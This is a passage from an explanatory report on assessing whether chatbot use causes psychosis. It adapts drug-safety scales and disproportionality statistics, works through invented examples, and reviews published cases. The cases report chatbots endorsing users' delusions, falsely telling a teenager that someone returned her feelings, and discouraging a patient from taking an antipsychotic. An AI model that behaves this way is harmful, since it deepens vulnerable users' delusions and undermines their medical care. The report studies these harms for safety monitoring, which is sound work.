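| 6. Did it reappear with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | No equivalent |
| 7. Did tests find the drug in the blood at a toxic level? | +1 | 0 | No equivalent |
| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose, or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | "Dose" needs a new definition |
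| 9. Did the patient react similarly to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | An earlier episode during heavy use of any chatbot |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | A clinician's examination, not a chat log alone |

LiverTox, a US National Institutes of Health reference on liver injury from drugs, gives rules for each answer. Two detailed published reports can be enough for the point on item 1, unless assessors find them inconclusive. Chatbot cases should score 0 on this item for now, because otherwise each new case report would make later cases look more probable, even if all the reports had the same weakness.

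Item 2 is too easy to satisfy. Read literally, it would give two points to a man who asked a chatbot for a recipe in 2023 and became psychotic in 2026. Assessors need to date the start of heavy use and compare that date with the date of the first symptom.

Items 6 and 7, which cover placebo response and toxic drug levels in the blood, have no practical equivalent for chatbots. A placebo chatbot would have to feel the same to the user but lack the feature suspected of causing harm, perhaps flattery, and clinics have no such chatbot. There is also no blood concentration to measure, and nobody has defined how much agreement from a chatbot is harmful.

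Item 8 could work if assessors decided in advance how to measure dose, such as by hours a day. The evidence would still be weaker than when a doctor doubles a drug dose and the patient then gets worse, because worsening symptoms can themselves increase chatbot use. For example, a man who is becoming manic may double his hours with the chatbot.

Item 10 requires evidence that the event happened, not evidence of what caused it. Psychosis has no laboratory test, but LiverTox accepts direct observation by a qualified person, so a psychiatrist's recorded examination would earn the point. A message in a chat log may look delusional without showing whether the user believed it.

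With items 1, 6 and 7 fixed at 0, a chatbot case can score at most 10. Unless the harm recurs when the person returns to the chatbot, the case can score at most 8 and cannot be rated "definite". This limit comes from the questionnaire and is not evidence about how safe chatbots are.

Item 5, on other causes, can move the total by three points, more than most other items. *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia* describes a patient who became psychotic on an antibiotic already known to cause psychosis. The case scored 4 ("possible") because the patient was taking other drugs that act on the nervous system. If the clinicians had ruled those out, it would have scored 7 ("probable").

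### The WHO-UMC categories

The other common method comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC). It has no points. Assessors weigh the whole case and choose one of six categories. The main criteria, which also appear in *Clinical characteristics and risk factors for cefaclor-induced immediate hypersensitivity*, a study of allergic reactions to an antibiotic, are roughly these:

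| Category | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing and response to withdrawal; disease and other drugs cannot explain the event; the event is a specific, recognised disorder or drug effect; recurrence on re-exposure, if necessary |
| Probable/likely | Reasonable timing and response to withdrawal; disease and other drugs are unlikely explanations; no re-exposure needed |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but disease or other drugs could also explain the event; information on withdrawal may be missing or unclear |
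| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional/unclassified | Assessors are waiting for more information |
| Unassessable/unclassifiable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can complete it |

A chatbot case could hardly be rated "certain", because grandiose delusions look much the same whether they follow cocaine, lost sleep or a long conversation with ChatGPT. The distinction between "probable" and "possible" matters more in practice, and it depends on how easily something else could explain the illness.

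### An invented case with two scores

Suppose a 29-year-old man with no psychiatric history starts using a chatbot for four hours a night on 1 March. By 20 March he is sleeping three hours a night and believes he has discovered a law of physics that governments want to suppress. He enters hospital on 28 March. The staff take his phone and give him an antipsychotic and sleeping tablets, and the delusion fades within two weeks. In June he stops his medication, starts a job with night shifts and goes back to the chatbot. Ten days later the delusion returns. (The whole case is invented.)

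The lenient score treats April as a dechallenge and June as a rechallenge. The strict score gives no credit for either.

| Item | Reason | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Previous conclusive reports | Published cases are inconclusive | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Event after exposure | Heavy use came before the first known delusion | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Improvement on stopping | He lost his phone, but also received treatment and slept | +1 | 0 |
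| 4. Recurrence on return | He resumed use, but also stopped medication and lost sleep | +2 | 0 |
| 5. Other causes | A drug screen was negative, but nobody knows when the sleep loss began | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Placebo | Not applicable | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Blood level | Not applicable | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Dose | Hours and symptoms rose together, so the direction is unclear | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Earlier similar reaction | None before March | 0 | 0 |
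| 10. Objective evidence | A psychiatrist recorded the delusion | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | **6 (probable)** | **3 (possible)** |

The strict score follows the LiverTox rules more closely. Those rules give no point for improvement that came from a nonspecific therapy or from treatment of the underlying disease, and they count an ambiguous recurrence as "do not know". The result also depends on item 5. If the assessor decided that sleep loss alone could have caused the illness, each total would fall by one point, to 5 and 2, and the labels would stay the same. If the assessor had ruled out every other cause, each total would rise by two points, to 8 and 5, and both would be "probable". Under the WHO-UMC system, the case would probably be "possible" on either reading, because a young man who has slept three hours a night could have become manic without a chatbot.

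A recurrence also scores two points no matter how likely a relapse was without the chatbot. Suppose a patient who stops antipsychotic treatment has a 30% chance of relapse within three months if the chatbot plays no part, and a 45% chance if it contributes (invented figures). A relapse is then only 1.5 times as likely if the chatbot contributes. An assessor who initially saw a 50% chance that the chatbot contributed should raise that to only 60% after a relapse, which is far from confirmation.

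Recurrence can be much stronger evidence with a drug. In *Corticosteroid-induced severe psychiatric manifestations in a patient with leptomeningeal metastases*, symptoms appeared within 24 to 36 hours of each exposure to a steroid, and the case scored 10 ("definite"). If psychosis had a 1% chance of starting in any such period without the drug and a 50% chance with it (these figures are again invented), a recurrence would raise a 50% probability that the drug was the cause to about 98%.

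Leftover exposure can spoil the test of stopping and restarting a drug. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a case in which clinicians waited two weeks before restarting semaglutide, which has a half-life of about a week, so roughly a quarter of the earlier exposure remained. They scored the case 7 but called the recurrence supportive, not confirmatory. With a chatbot, the saved conversations, the product's memory feature and the belief itself may all remain after the patient logs off.

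### Three published cases

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional treated at the University of California, San Francisco. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but had never been psychotic or manic. After what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call, she began using GPT-4o. During another sleepless night, she pressed it to help her find a digital version of her brother, who had died three years earlier. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him.

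The timing suggests the chatbot could have contributed, but the patient's sleep loss came first. She was also taking a prescribed stimulant, had a mood disorder and described a long-standing tendency to magical thinking. In hospital, her doctors started antipsychotics, withheld the stimulant, tapered her antidepressant and gave her a sedative for sleep. The delusions resolved and she went home after seven days. Because so much changed at once, her recovery is weak evidence about whether stopping the chatbot helped.

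Her relapse partly resembles a positive rechallenge. After discharge, her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and antidepressant, and she resumed long conversations with ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep on a trip, she again believed that she was in contact with her brother. By then she had been moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports a coincidental role for the chatbot. The change of model was a little like a placebo test, since GPT-5 was a similar product that gave less agreeable replies, but the comparison is weak because she had also stopped her antipsychotic.

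Pierre and colleagues find the log from before the first admission more persuasive, and conclude that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming the delusions. In Live Science's *A woman experienced delusions of communicating with her dead brother*, Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University, considered the chatbot unlikely to be the sole cause. These views are compatible because the chatbot could have contributed without being the only cause. The case would score 5 ("probable") on the Naranjo scale if it received points for the recovery and relapse and lost one for other causes. Without the points for recovery and relapse, it would score 2 ("possible").

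In a case from London, a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, a liquid psilocybin preparation, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the following week he slept about five hours in six nights and believed that his brain had been "rewired and perfected". He talked at length with ChatGPT-4o for what he called "post-psychedelic integration". *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes the drugs as the more likely cause and any contribution from the chatbot as speculative. Debt, stress at work and a bereavement may also have contributed.

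Naranjo and colleagues advise scoring each suspected cause separately when a patient has taken several drugs. In this case the drugs would score about 3. They would get one point for being known causes, two for timing and one for the clinical examination, and lose one because there are other possible causes. The chatbot would score about 0, because it is unclear whether heavy use began before the first symptoms. Ranking the drugs above the chatbot matches the clinicians' opinion.

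Here too, stopping the chatbot coincided with treatment. The ward's care plan included "no ChatGPT" while he was taking an antipsychotic and sleeping normally for the first time in weeks. During a later hospital stay he stopped the antipsychotic and continued to recover, so medication doesn't explain the whole recovery. But he was also abstaining from psychedelics, and drug-induced episodes often fade with time. He had cut down his chatbot use when the report ended, so there was no rechallenge.

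The evidence that the chatbot interfered with treatment is stronger. In the emergency department, the patient refused the antipsychotic olanzapine, citing advice from a chatbot, and the transcript contains replies discouraging him from taking it. He accepted the drug after admission, so the delay was short. After recovering, he entered the same prompt into a different model and received a reply suggesting that he speak to a doctor. This informal comparison shows that a different answer was possible, but a single prompt cannot reproduce a long conversation.

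*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a British emergency department after seven days of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had a low-grade fever and a fast heartbeat, believed she had special powers, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her chat log began three months earlier and contained thousands of messages. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, the chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. It also told her, falsely, that someone she liked returned her feelings.

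The log shows heavy use well before the known psychosis, so the evidence on timing is better than in the other two cases. However, the girl had a family history of mood disorder and earlier depressive symptoms, had probably caught a virus, and had been consuming energy drinks. Hospital tests found no underlying physical disease. Her parents took her phone, and her manic symptoms resolved over three weeks of intensive home treatment with olanzapine and a short course of sedatives. About two months after she first came to hospital, she had a depressive episode, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. The diagnosis makes it more likely that she would have become manic at some point anyway, but the chatbot may still have brought the episode forward or made it worse. Aquilina does not report what happened if she returned to chatbots. The case would score about 2 ("possible") on the Naranjo scale.

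The girl later said that she would "stay up at night for 5 hours speaking to it". This complicates item 5, because sleep loss may be a separate cause or may be how the chatbot did harm. Subtracting a point for sleep loss is fair if the patient opened the app because she couldn't sleep, but if the chatbot kept her awake, the subtraction treats its effect as evidence that it didn't contribute. Both apply to the UCSF patient, whose work kept her awake at first and who spent the following night in the conversation.

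### When the illness comes first

Reverse causation is the main rival explanation in many cases. Karthik Sarma, one of the UCSF psychiatrists, compared heavy chatbot use to one patient's habit of taking many showers when becoming manic, which is a symptom of the mania and not its cause. In an interview with López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Sarma described two alternatives to reverse causation. Chatbot use might trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or it might make an illness start sooner or become more severe in someone already predisposed.

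To distinguish these in a single patient, assessors need to date the first sign of illness using records other than the chatbot account. Sleep tracker data, work emails, bank records or messages to friends may show when the person began to change. Suppose a tracker shows that a woman's sleep fell from seven hours to four on 3 March, while her chatbot use stayed at ten minutes a day until 10 March. Reverse causation is then the first explanation to consider. If her use had risen a month before her sleep changed, reverse causation would be less likely but still possible, because psychosis can develop for months before anyone notices.

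If a patient's psychosis led to heavy chatbot use, a change in the illness after particular conversations would be evidence that the use then made it worse. For example, a vague sense of importance might become a detailed plan overnight. If heavy use were only a symptom, treating the illness should reduce the use, while removing the chatbot alone should not affect the illness. Clinicians rarely see the effect of removing the chatbot alone, because they will not withhold treatment from a psychotic patient.

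### What a dated chat log can settle

A complete, dated log can show when and for how long someone used the chatbot, and what the chatbot wrote. It can also help separate the theme of a delusion from its details. In the UCSF case, the patient introduced the idea that her brother had left an AI version of himself and asked the chatbot to use "magical realism energy". The chatbot warned that it could not replace him or provide a "full consciousness download", but it also listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". The log supports the conclusion that she supplied the central belief and the chatbot added material that made it seem possible.

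A transcript cannot show when a user first had an idea. A belief may form offline or on another website weeks before the user mentions it to the chatbot. Evidence of influence is stronger if the chatbot mentions a theme first, but the user may have steered it there in an earlier conversation. The London clinicians had a full transcript of one discussion and still could not rule out that instructions in a separate chat had made the replies so supportive. An assessor should therefore ask for every conversation from the period, along with custom instructions and saved memories.

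Longer logs are harder to review by hand. The 19 users in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* had exchanged 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, so the researchers used a language model to label them. Two people checked some of the labels and confirmed 82 of the 133 messages marked as violent thoughts and 69 of the 81 marked as suicidal thoughts. A model can find passages worth reading, but a person should check them before they count as evidence in a case. The researchers also could not determine which model had written the replies to nine of the 19 users.

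Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people with delusional episodes to test whether chatbots merely echo their users. They labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, then modelled how each endorsement changed the odds of later ones. In the model, a delusional message's influence starts at strength β and fades exponentially at rate λ, so it halves every ln 2/λ turns.

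Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot (β = 5.68, half-life 0.46 turns). The chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted longer (β = 1.25, half-life 0.81 turns), and became the larger effect after about two turns. The strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. When Mehta and colleagues removed the path from chatbot to user, the model fitted the data much worse (likelihood-ratio statistic 2,988, three degrees of freedom), which is evidence against the chatbot simply echoing users.

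The study by Mehta and colleagues is weaker evidence about cause. It relied on Granger causality, which means that one series of events helps predict a second series better than the second series' own past does alone. A hidden factor can produce the same pattern. For example, if a user becomes more manic as the night goes on, the chatbot's replies may predict the user's next messages without changing the user's state of mind. The labels are also imperfect. Of the user messages that the automated labeller marked as delusional, about a third were not delusional according to a majority of three human raters. The labels also don't measure how firmly people believed what they wrote.

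Mehta and colleagues could not run a decisive experiment because it would be unethical to try to induce long delusional episodes. Their averages show that influence in both directions is plausible, but can't establish whether a particular patient would have stayed well without the chatbot. The study that UCSF and Stanford planned in 2026 would compare chat logs with patients' psychiatric histories and treatment records, which could at least help show when the illness began without relying on the conversations.

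### How well assessors agree

Naranjo and colleagues tested their scale on 63 published reports of suspected drug reactions. Two physicians and four pharmacists first classified the reports using the usual definitions, and pairs of raters agreed on only 41% to 57% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.21 and 0.37. When the raters used the scale's ten questions, agreement rose to between 83% and 92% and kappa to between 0.69 and 0.86. Item 5 caused the most disagreement, and pharmacists were more likely than physicians to answer "do not know".

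Others have had less success with the Naranjo scale. LiverTox cites a 2008 test in which two reviewers used it to assess 225 cases of suspected liver injury. They agreed on 45% of cases, with a kappa of 0.17. With RUCAM, a scale designed for liver injury, they agreed on 72%, with a kappa of 0.71. LiverTox criticises the Naranjo scale for lacking specific times to onset and recovery and a list of diagnoses to exclude.

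These results suggest that a questionnaire written for chatbots could work better than an adapted drug scale. It might specify how soon after heavy use the first symptom must appear, and list sleep loss, recent drug use, medication changes and bipolar disorder as other explanations to check. It should also include a rule for scoring sleep loss that the chatbot may have caused. Researchers would then need to test it on real chatbot cases, because the published agreement figures come from drug reactions, many of which have clearer timing and known mechanisms.

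### Language models as assessors

Drug regulators receive far more reports than experts can assess, so researchers have tried to automate the assessment. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* uses one prompt that has a model reason through the Naranjo scale step by step and another that has it answer each question separately before adding up the score. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) also has models answer the questions one at a time. In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026), one AI agent summarises the medical literature, and another combines the summary with the patient's details to rate plausibility as high, medium or low. With chatbots, this design could repeat the problem with item 1, because the rating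 might rise as inconclusive case reports accumulate.

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality Assessment*, tested four models on the WHO-UMC categories. They drew 337 pairs, each of one drug and the patient's adverse event, from 55 reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's database. Three experts classified every pair, and the majority verdict served as the standard. In a first pilot the experts did not agree well enough to continue. After discussing how to interpret the criteria, they reached a kappa of 0.64 in a second pilot and 0.76 in the main test.

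The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the experts' verdict in 80% of assessments, with a kappa of 0.64. The experts had rated 61% of the pairs "unlikely", so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 61%. The model matched the experts on 91% of the "unlikely" pairs but only 28% of the "possible" ones. It rated 41% of the "possible" pairs "unlikely" and 32% "probable".

The test was easier than real work in some respects, because every report had exact dates for each drug and the researchers had arranged the information in a standard format. They also had to add reports to get any "certain" verdicts, which require a positive rechallenge. Only 0.4% of the 1.48 million reports from 2024 recorded one. Newer models have replaced all four and may do better, but "possible" covers cases with missing information and competing explanations, and experts also disagree about such cases.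 Ha and colleagues recommend using the models to sort reports and sending every case rated "possible" to an expert, which for chatbots could mean most cases.

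## Testing whether a harm is reported disproportionately often

Disproportionality analysis tests whether a harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. An assessor who judges chatbot cases one at a time will rate many of them only "possible", but a large set of reports may still show a pattern.

Drug regulators compare each harm's share of a drug's reports because they often don't know how many people took the drug. Report databases contain no reliable count of users, as Hammad, Naylor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*. A product with twice as many users may attract twice as many reports of every kind, but each harm's share of those reports would stay the same. An unusually high share therefore needs some other explanation, which may be who sends the reports rather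 than the product itself.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a register holds 2,000 reports about chatbots, with no duplicates, and 200 of them concern chatbot A. (Chatbots A, B and C and all their figures are invented.)

| | Delusions | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 40 (a) | 160 (b) | 200 |
| All other chatbots | 60 (c) | 1,740 (d) | 1,800 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

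The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which divides the share of delusions among chatbot A's reports by their share among the other chatbots' reports:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (40/200) / (60/1,800) = 0.20 / 0.033 = 6.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. For chatbot A, the odds that a report concerns delusions are 40 to 160, or 0.25. For the other chatbots they are 60 to 1,740, or about 0.034.

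ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad / bc = (40 × 1,740) / (160 × 60) = 7.25

The ROR and PRR are close when the harm is a small share of all reports, and they diverge as that share grows. Swapping the rows and columns of the table changes the PRR but not the ROR. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) defines the PRR the other way round, as chatbot A's share of the delusion reports divided by its share of the other reports. With these figures, that definition gives 4.75, so published PRRs are comparable only if they use the same formula.

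To find a 95% confidence interval for the ROR, analysts take its natural logarithm, which varies roughly like a normal distribution, with this standard error:

SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) = √(0.0250 + 0.0063 + 0.0167 + 0.0006) ≈ 0.220

The logarithm of 7.25 is 1.981. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.220 gives 1.549 and 2.413, which convert back to an interval of about 4.7 to 11.2. Half of the uncertainty (measured as variance) comes from the 40 delusion reports on chatbot A, so thousands more reports about other chatbots would narrow the interval only a little. Real drug data give intervals of similar relative width. In *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 39 reports of rhabdomyolysis (muscle breakdown) among young people taking the antidepressant fluoxetine. The ROR was 4.26,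 with an interval of 2.81 to 6.45.

The information component (IC) starts from the number of reports one would expect if product and harm were unrelated. Chatbot A has 10% of all reports, so it should have 10% of the 100 delusion reports:

E = (a + b)(a + c) / N = (200 × 100) / 2,000 = 10

The observed number, O, is 40. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between them, after adding 0.5 to each:

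IC = log₂[(O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)] = log₂(40.5 / 10.5) ≈ 1.95

An IC of 0 means that the register holds as many reports as expected, 1 means about twice as many and 2 about four times as many. The ratio of observed to expected reports is lower than the PRR because chatbot A's own reports contribute to the expected number. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, a study of eye drops, gives an approximate 95% interval:

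- Lower limit: IC − 3.3(O + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2(O + 0.5)^(−3/2) ≈ 1.42
- Upper limit: IC + 2.4(O + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 0.5(O + 0.5)^(−3/2) ≈ 2.32

On the ordinary scale, chatbot A has between 2.7 and 5.0 times as many delusion reports as expected.

The PRR depends on which harms get reported, so a PRR of 6 does not mean that chatbot A's users are six times as likely to become delusional. Suppose its maker starts sending routine complaints to a private help desk, so that the register receives only 80 reports of other harms instead of 160. The PRR rises to 10 and the ROR to 14.5, although no more users have become delusional. Publicity about delusions can also distort the table by inflating the count of 40 delusion reports. The confidence intervals reflect only chance variation and cannot correct for either effect.

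### What shrinkage does to small counts

Suppose chatbot B, one of the other chatbots, has only four reports in the register, and two of them concern delusions. Since 5% of all reports concern delusions, the expected number is 0.2, so chatbot B has ten times as many as expected. Its ROR is 19.4, with an interval from 2.7 to 139. Chatbot B looks worse than chatbot A, but if one of its two delusion reports were misclassified, correcting it would halve the count.

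Shrinkage pulls an extreme ratio towards 1 when few reports support it. The IC formula does this by adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts. Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2011) set out this approach in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*. For chatbot B, the ratio falls from 10 to 2.5/0.7, or about 3.6. For chatbot A, it falls only from 4.0 to 3.9, because adding half a report changes a count of 40 very little. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression*, a study of a dangerous reaction to antipsychotics, uses the same adjustment in a related measure for drug interactions and explains that 0.5 is enough to stop one or two reports from raising an alarm.

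The added halves also have a Bayesian interpretation. Before looking at the counts, the analyst assumes that λ, the underlying ratio of reports to expected reports for one product and one harm, follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities. Both parameters are set to 0.5, which gives λ a mean of 1. After O reports, the mean of λ becomes (O + 0.5)/(E + 0.5). In an example from Tan and colleagues, one report where only 0.01 was expected gives a raw ratio of 100 but a shrunken estimate of 2.94.

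The value of 0.5 is a convention. Empirical Bayes methods instead use the whole database to decide how strongly to shrink. The best-known is the Multi-item Gamma-Poisson Shrinker (MGPS), which William DuMouchel developed in the 1990s. It works as follows:

1. For every pair of a product and a harm, calculate the observed and expected numbers of reports.
2. Assume that each observed number varies by chance around λE, following a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts.
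3. Assume that the values of λ come from a mixture of two gamma distributions, one for the many pairs with no association and one for the few with a strong association.
4. Find the five numbers that describe this mixture (two for each distribution and one for their relative weight) by choosing those that make all the observed counts most probable.
5. For each pair, combine the fitted mixture with the pair's own counts to get a range of plausible values for λ.

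The result is the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM). *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) defines it by averaging the logarithm of λ over the plausible values of λ and then exponentiating.

Suppose step 4 found that 90% of pairs belong to a group with an average λ of 1, and 10% to a group with an average of 4. (In this invented mixture, the first gamma distribution has shape 10 and rate 10, and the second has shape 2 and rate 0.5.) Chatbot B's two reports raise the probability that it belongs to the high group from 10% to about 44%. Chatbot A's 40 reports raise the same probability to more than 99%. The measures then compare as follows:

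| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion reports, observed and expected | 40 and 10 | 2 and 0.2 |
| Observed/expected | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| ROR (95% interval) | 7.25 (4.7 to 11.2) | 19.4 (2.7 to 139) |
| IC (95% interval) | 1.95 (1.42 to 2.32) | 1.84 (−0.76 to 3.23) |
| EBGM (lower end of 90% interval) | 3.95 (3.0) | 2.2 (0.75) |

Shrinkage reverses the ranking. It could also delay the discovery of a real problem with chatbot B until more reports arrive.

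Regulators and drug companies have used MGPS for two decades, according to *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026). It also warns that simple empirical Bayes understates uncertainty because it treats the fitted mixture as if it were known exactly. This matters little in a huge drug database. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2025), in *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance*, used US data covering 6,039 types of event and about 64 million report counts. But a register of ten chatbots and eight kinds of harm would have only 80 chatbot-harm pairs from which to estimate the mixture's five parameters, and a few odd counts could change them substantially.

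### Thresholds and false alarms

Analysts usually set a threshold for each measure in advance. When a product and harm exceed it, they have a "signal of disproportionate reporting", which is a reason to read the cases. Yuan and colleagues used a typical set of thresholds:

| Measure | Threshold | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 3 reports, PRR of 2 or more, chi-squared of 4 or more | Yes | No |
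| ROR | At least 3 reports, lower 95% limit above 1 | Yes | No |
| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0 | Yes | No |
| EBGM | Lower end of 90% interval above 2 | Yes | No |

Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from those expected by chance. For chatbot A, it is about 105. Chatbot B fails the ROR test only because it does not meet the three-report minimum.

These cut-offs are conventions and vary between studies. *Data Mining in Drug Safety*, a review of published practice, found PRR thresholds of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* treats an EBGM lower limit above 1 as strong evidence, whereas Yuan and colleagues required a lower limit of 2.

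According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), the thresholds affect performance more than the choice of measure does. If they are too low, staff waste time on false alarms, and if they are too high, real reactions are detected late or missed. To reduce false alarms, the agency prefers raising the minimum number of reports over raising the minimum ratio. A product that increases a risk by half may never reach a high ratio, however many reports arrive. The agency also notes that the longer a drug has been on the market, the smaller the proportion of alarms that prove correct.

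Even a strict-looking threshold produces many false alarms if analysts test enough pairs. Suppose, in another invented example, that a register covers 20 chatbots and 50 harms, and none of the 1,000 pairs has a real association. The lower end of a 95% interval will exceed 1 by chance in about 2.5% of tests, which gives roughly 25 false alarms. An analyst who reported only the most striking one could make it look like a discovery. Checking that all four measures agree would not help much, because they use the same four counts.

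Biased reporting can cause false alarms that collecting more reports will not remove. Hammad and colleagues describe an early analysis that found disproportionately many reports of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, among people taking cholesterol-lowering statins. An investigation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and later population studies found no increased risk.

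Published analyses often omit such limits. In *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection*, Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) cite research in which over 75% of published studies omitted details needed to understand or repeat the analysis, and more than two thirds overstated or misinterpreted their findings. Under their checklist, READUS-PV, researchers should state their thresholds, justify how they grouped products and harms, and identify the comparison group. Each of these choices could change the result of a chatbot analysis.

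### What counts as one product

Drug databases can group reports by active ingredient or by brand. A chatbot register could group them by company, model version or feature.

Grouping reports by company gives the largest numbers but mixes very different products. Suppose chatbot A's maker also sells image and coding tools, which have a total of 200 reports, none about delusions. Then 40 of the company's 400 reports would be about delusions, and the PRR would fall from 6 to 3. A company with many unrelated products could therefore look safer than one that sells only a chatbot.

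Grouping by version makes more sense if versions behave differently, and some evidence suggests that they do. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found a high number of cases after the release of GPT-4o, although its design could not show that the model caused them. It also cites simulations in which GPT-4o performed particularly badly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas.

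Suppose chatbot A's reports divide evenly between an old and a new version, with 30 delusion reports on the old one and 10 on the new. Compared with the other chatbots, the old version has an ROR of 12.4 (interval 7.5 to 20.5) and the new one 3.2 (1.6 to 6.5). The combined ROR of 7.25 is too low for the old version and too high for the new one. But many reporters will not know which version they used, and even a full chat log does not always show it. If the analyst drops reports with no version, the counts shrink, and the remaining reports may come mainly from technically skilled users.

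A feature such as memory or voice can appear in several companies' products, so an analyst could treat it like a class of drugs. The main difficulty is that reporters record features unevenly. A psychiatrist who reports a delusion may state whether memory was on, while a user with a minor complaint probably won't. Suppose 30 of chatbot A's 40 delusion reports mention memory, compared with 20 of its other 160 reports. Delusions would then make up 60% of the reports that mention memory and about 7% of the rest, a ninefold difference that could come entirely from uneven recording. The comparison would be informative only if every reporter answered the same questions.

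Many people also use more than one product. Hammad and colleagues describe "signal leakage", in which analysts blame one drug for a harm caused by another the patient was taking. Someone who uses a companion app at night and a general assistant at work could generate a report on each. A register should therefore list every chatbot the person used and mark the one the reporter suspects.

### Which products to compare with

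Background reports, which are about the comparison products, show what share of reports would be expected to mention delusions if the product being tested had no particular link to them. The European Medicines Agency assumes that the background reports cover a diverse selection of products, most of them unrelated to the harm.

A register that contains only chatbots may violate this assumption. If every chatbot caused delusions to the same extent, delusions could make up 20% of each one's reports, and every PRR would be 1. The analysis can therefore identify a chatbot that differs from the others but can't show whether chatbots in general are harmful.

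An analyst studying chatbots as a group would need to compare them with other products, such as search engines, social networks and video games. Suppose these had 8,000 reports, of which 40 concerned delusions (0.5%). Delusions make up 5% of the chatbot reports, so the PRR for chatbots would be 10. But few people would think of reporting a search engine after a relative became delusional, even if he had spent every night searching for evidence of a conspiracy. Much of the tenfold difference could therefore reflect what people believe about the products.

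A narrower comparison can remove other biases. Some early analyses linked SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of diabetes drugs, to sudden kidney injury. Diabetes itself can damage the kidneys, so patients on these drugs are at higher risk than patients in general. Hammad and colleagues report that the signal disappeared when researchers used an active comparator, a drug that doctors give to similar patients. *Association of GnRH agonists with depression and suicide/self-injury* dealt with the same problem by restricting its data to patients with the five conditions that the drugs mainly treat, since illnesses such as cancer can themselves lead to depression.

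The equivalent for chatbots would be to compare people who use them for the same purpose. Suppose 120 of chatbot A's 200 reports concern people who sought emotional support, compared with 150 of the 1,800 reports on other chatbots:

| Purpose of use | Chatbot A: delusions/all reports | Other chatbots: delusions/all reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 39/120 (32.5%) | 45/150 (30.0%) | 1.1 |
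| Anything else | 1/80 (1.3%) | 15/1,650 (0.9%) | 1.4 |
| Everyone | 40/200 (20.0%) | 60/1,800 (3.3%) | 6.0 |

In this example, nearly all of the sixfold difference arises because chatbot A attracts more people who seek emotional support. But chatbot A may still cause some of the harm. If its design leads casual users to rely on it emotionally, the purpose of use is partly an effect of the product, and adjusting for it would hide some of the harm.

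The European Medicines Agency found that in large international databases, analysing subgroups separately, for example by age or country, works better than analysing all reports together, but it may not help in small databases. Hammad and colleagues are more sceptical, because small subgroups produce unstable ratios and reports often lack the details needed to form the groups properly. It would be worth planning to group chatbot reports by purpose of use, provided that reporters record it for minor harms as well as serious ones.

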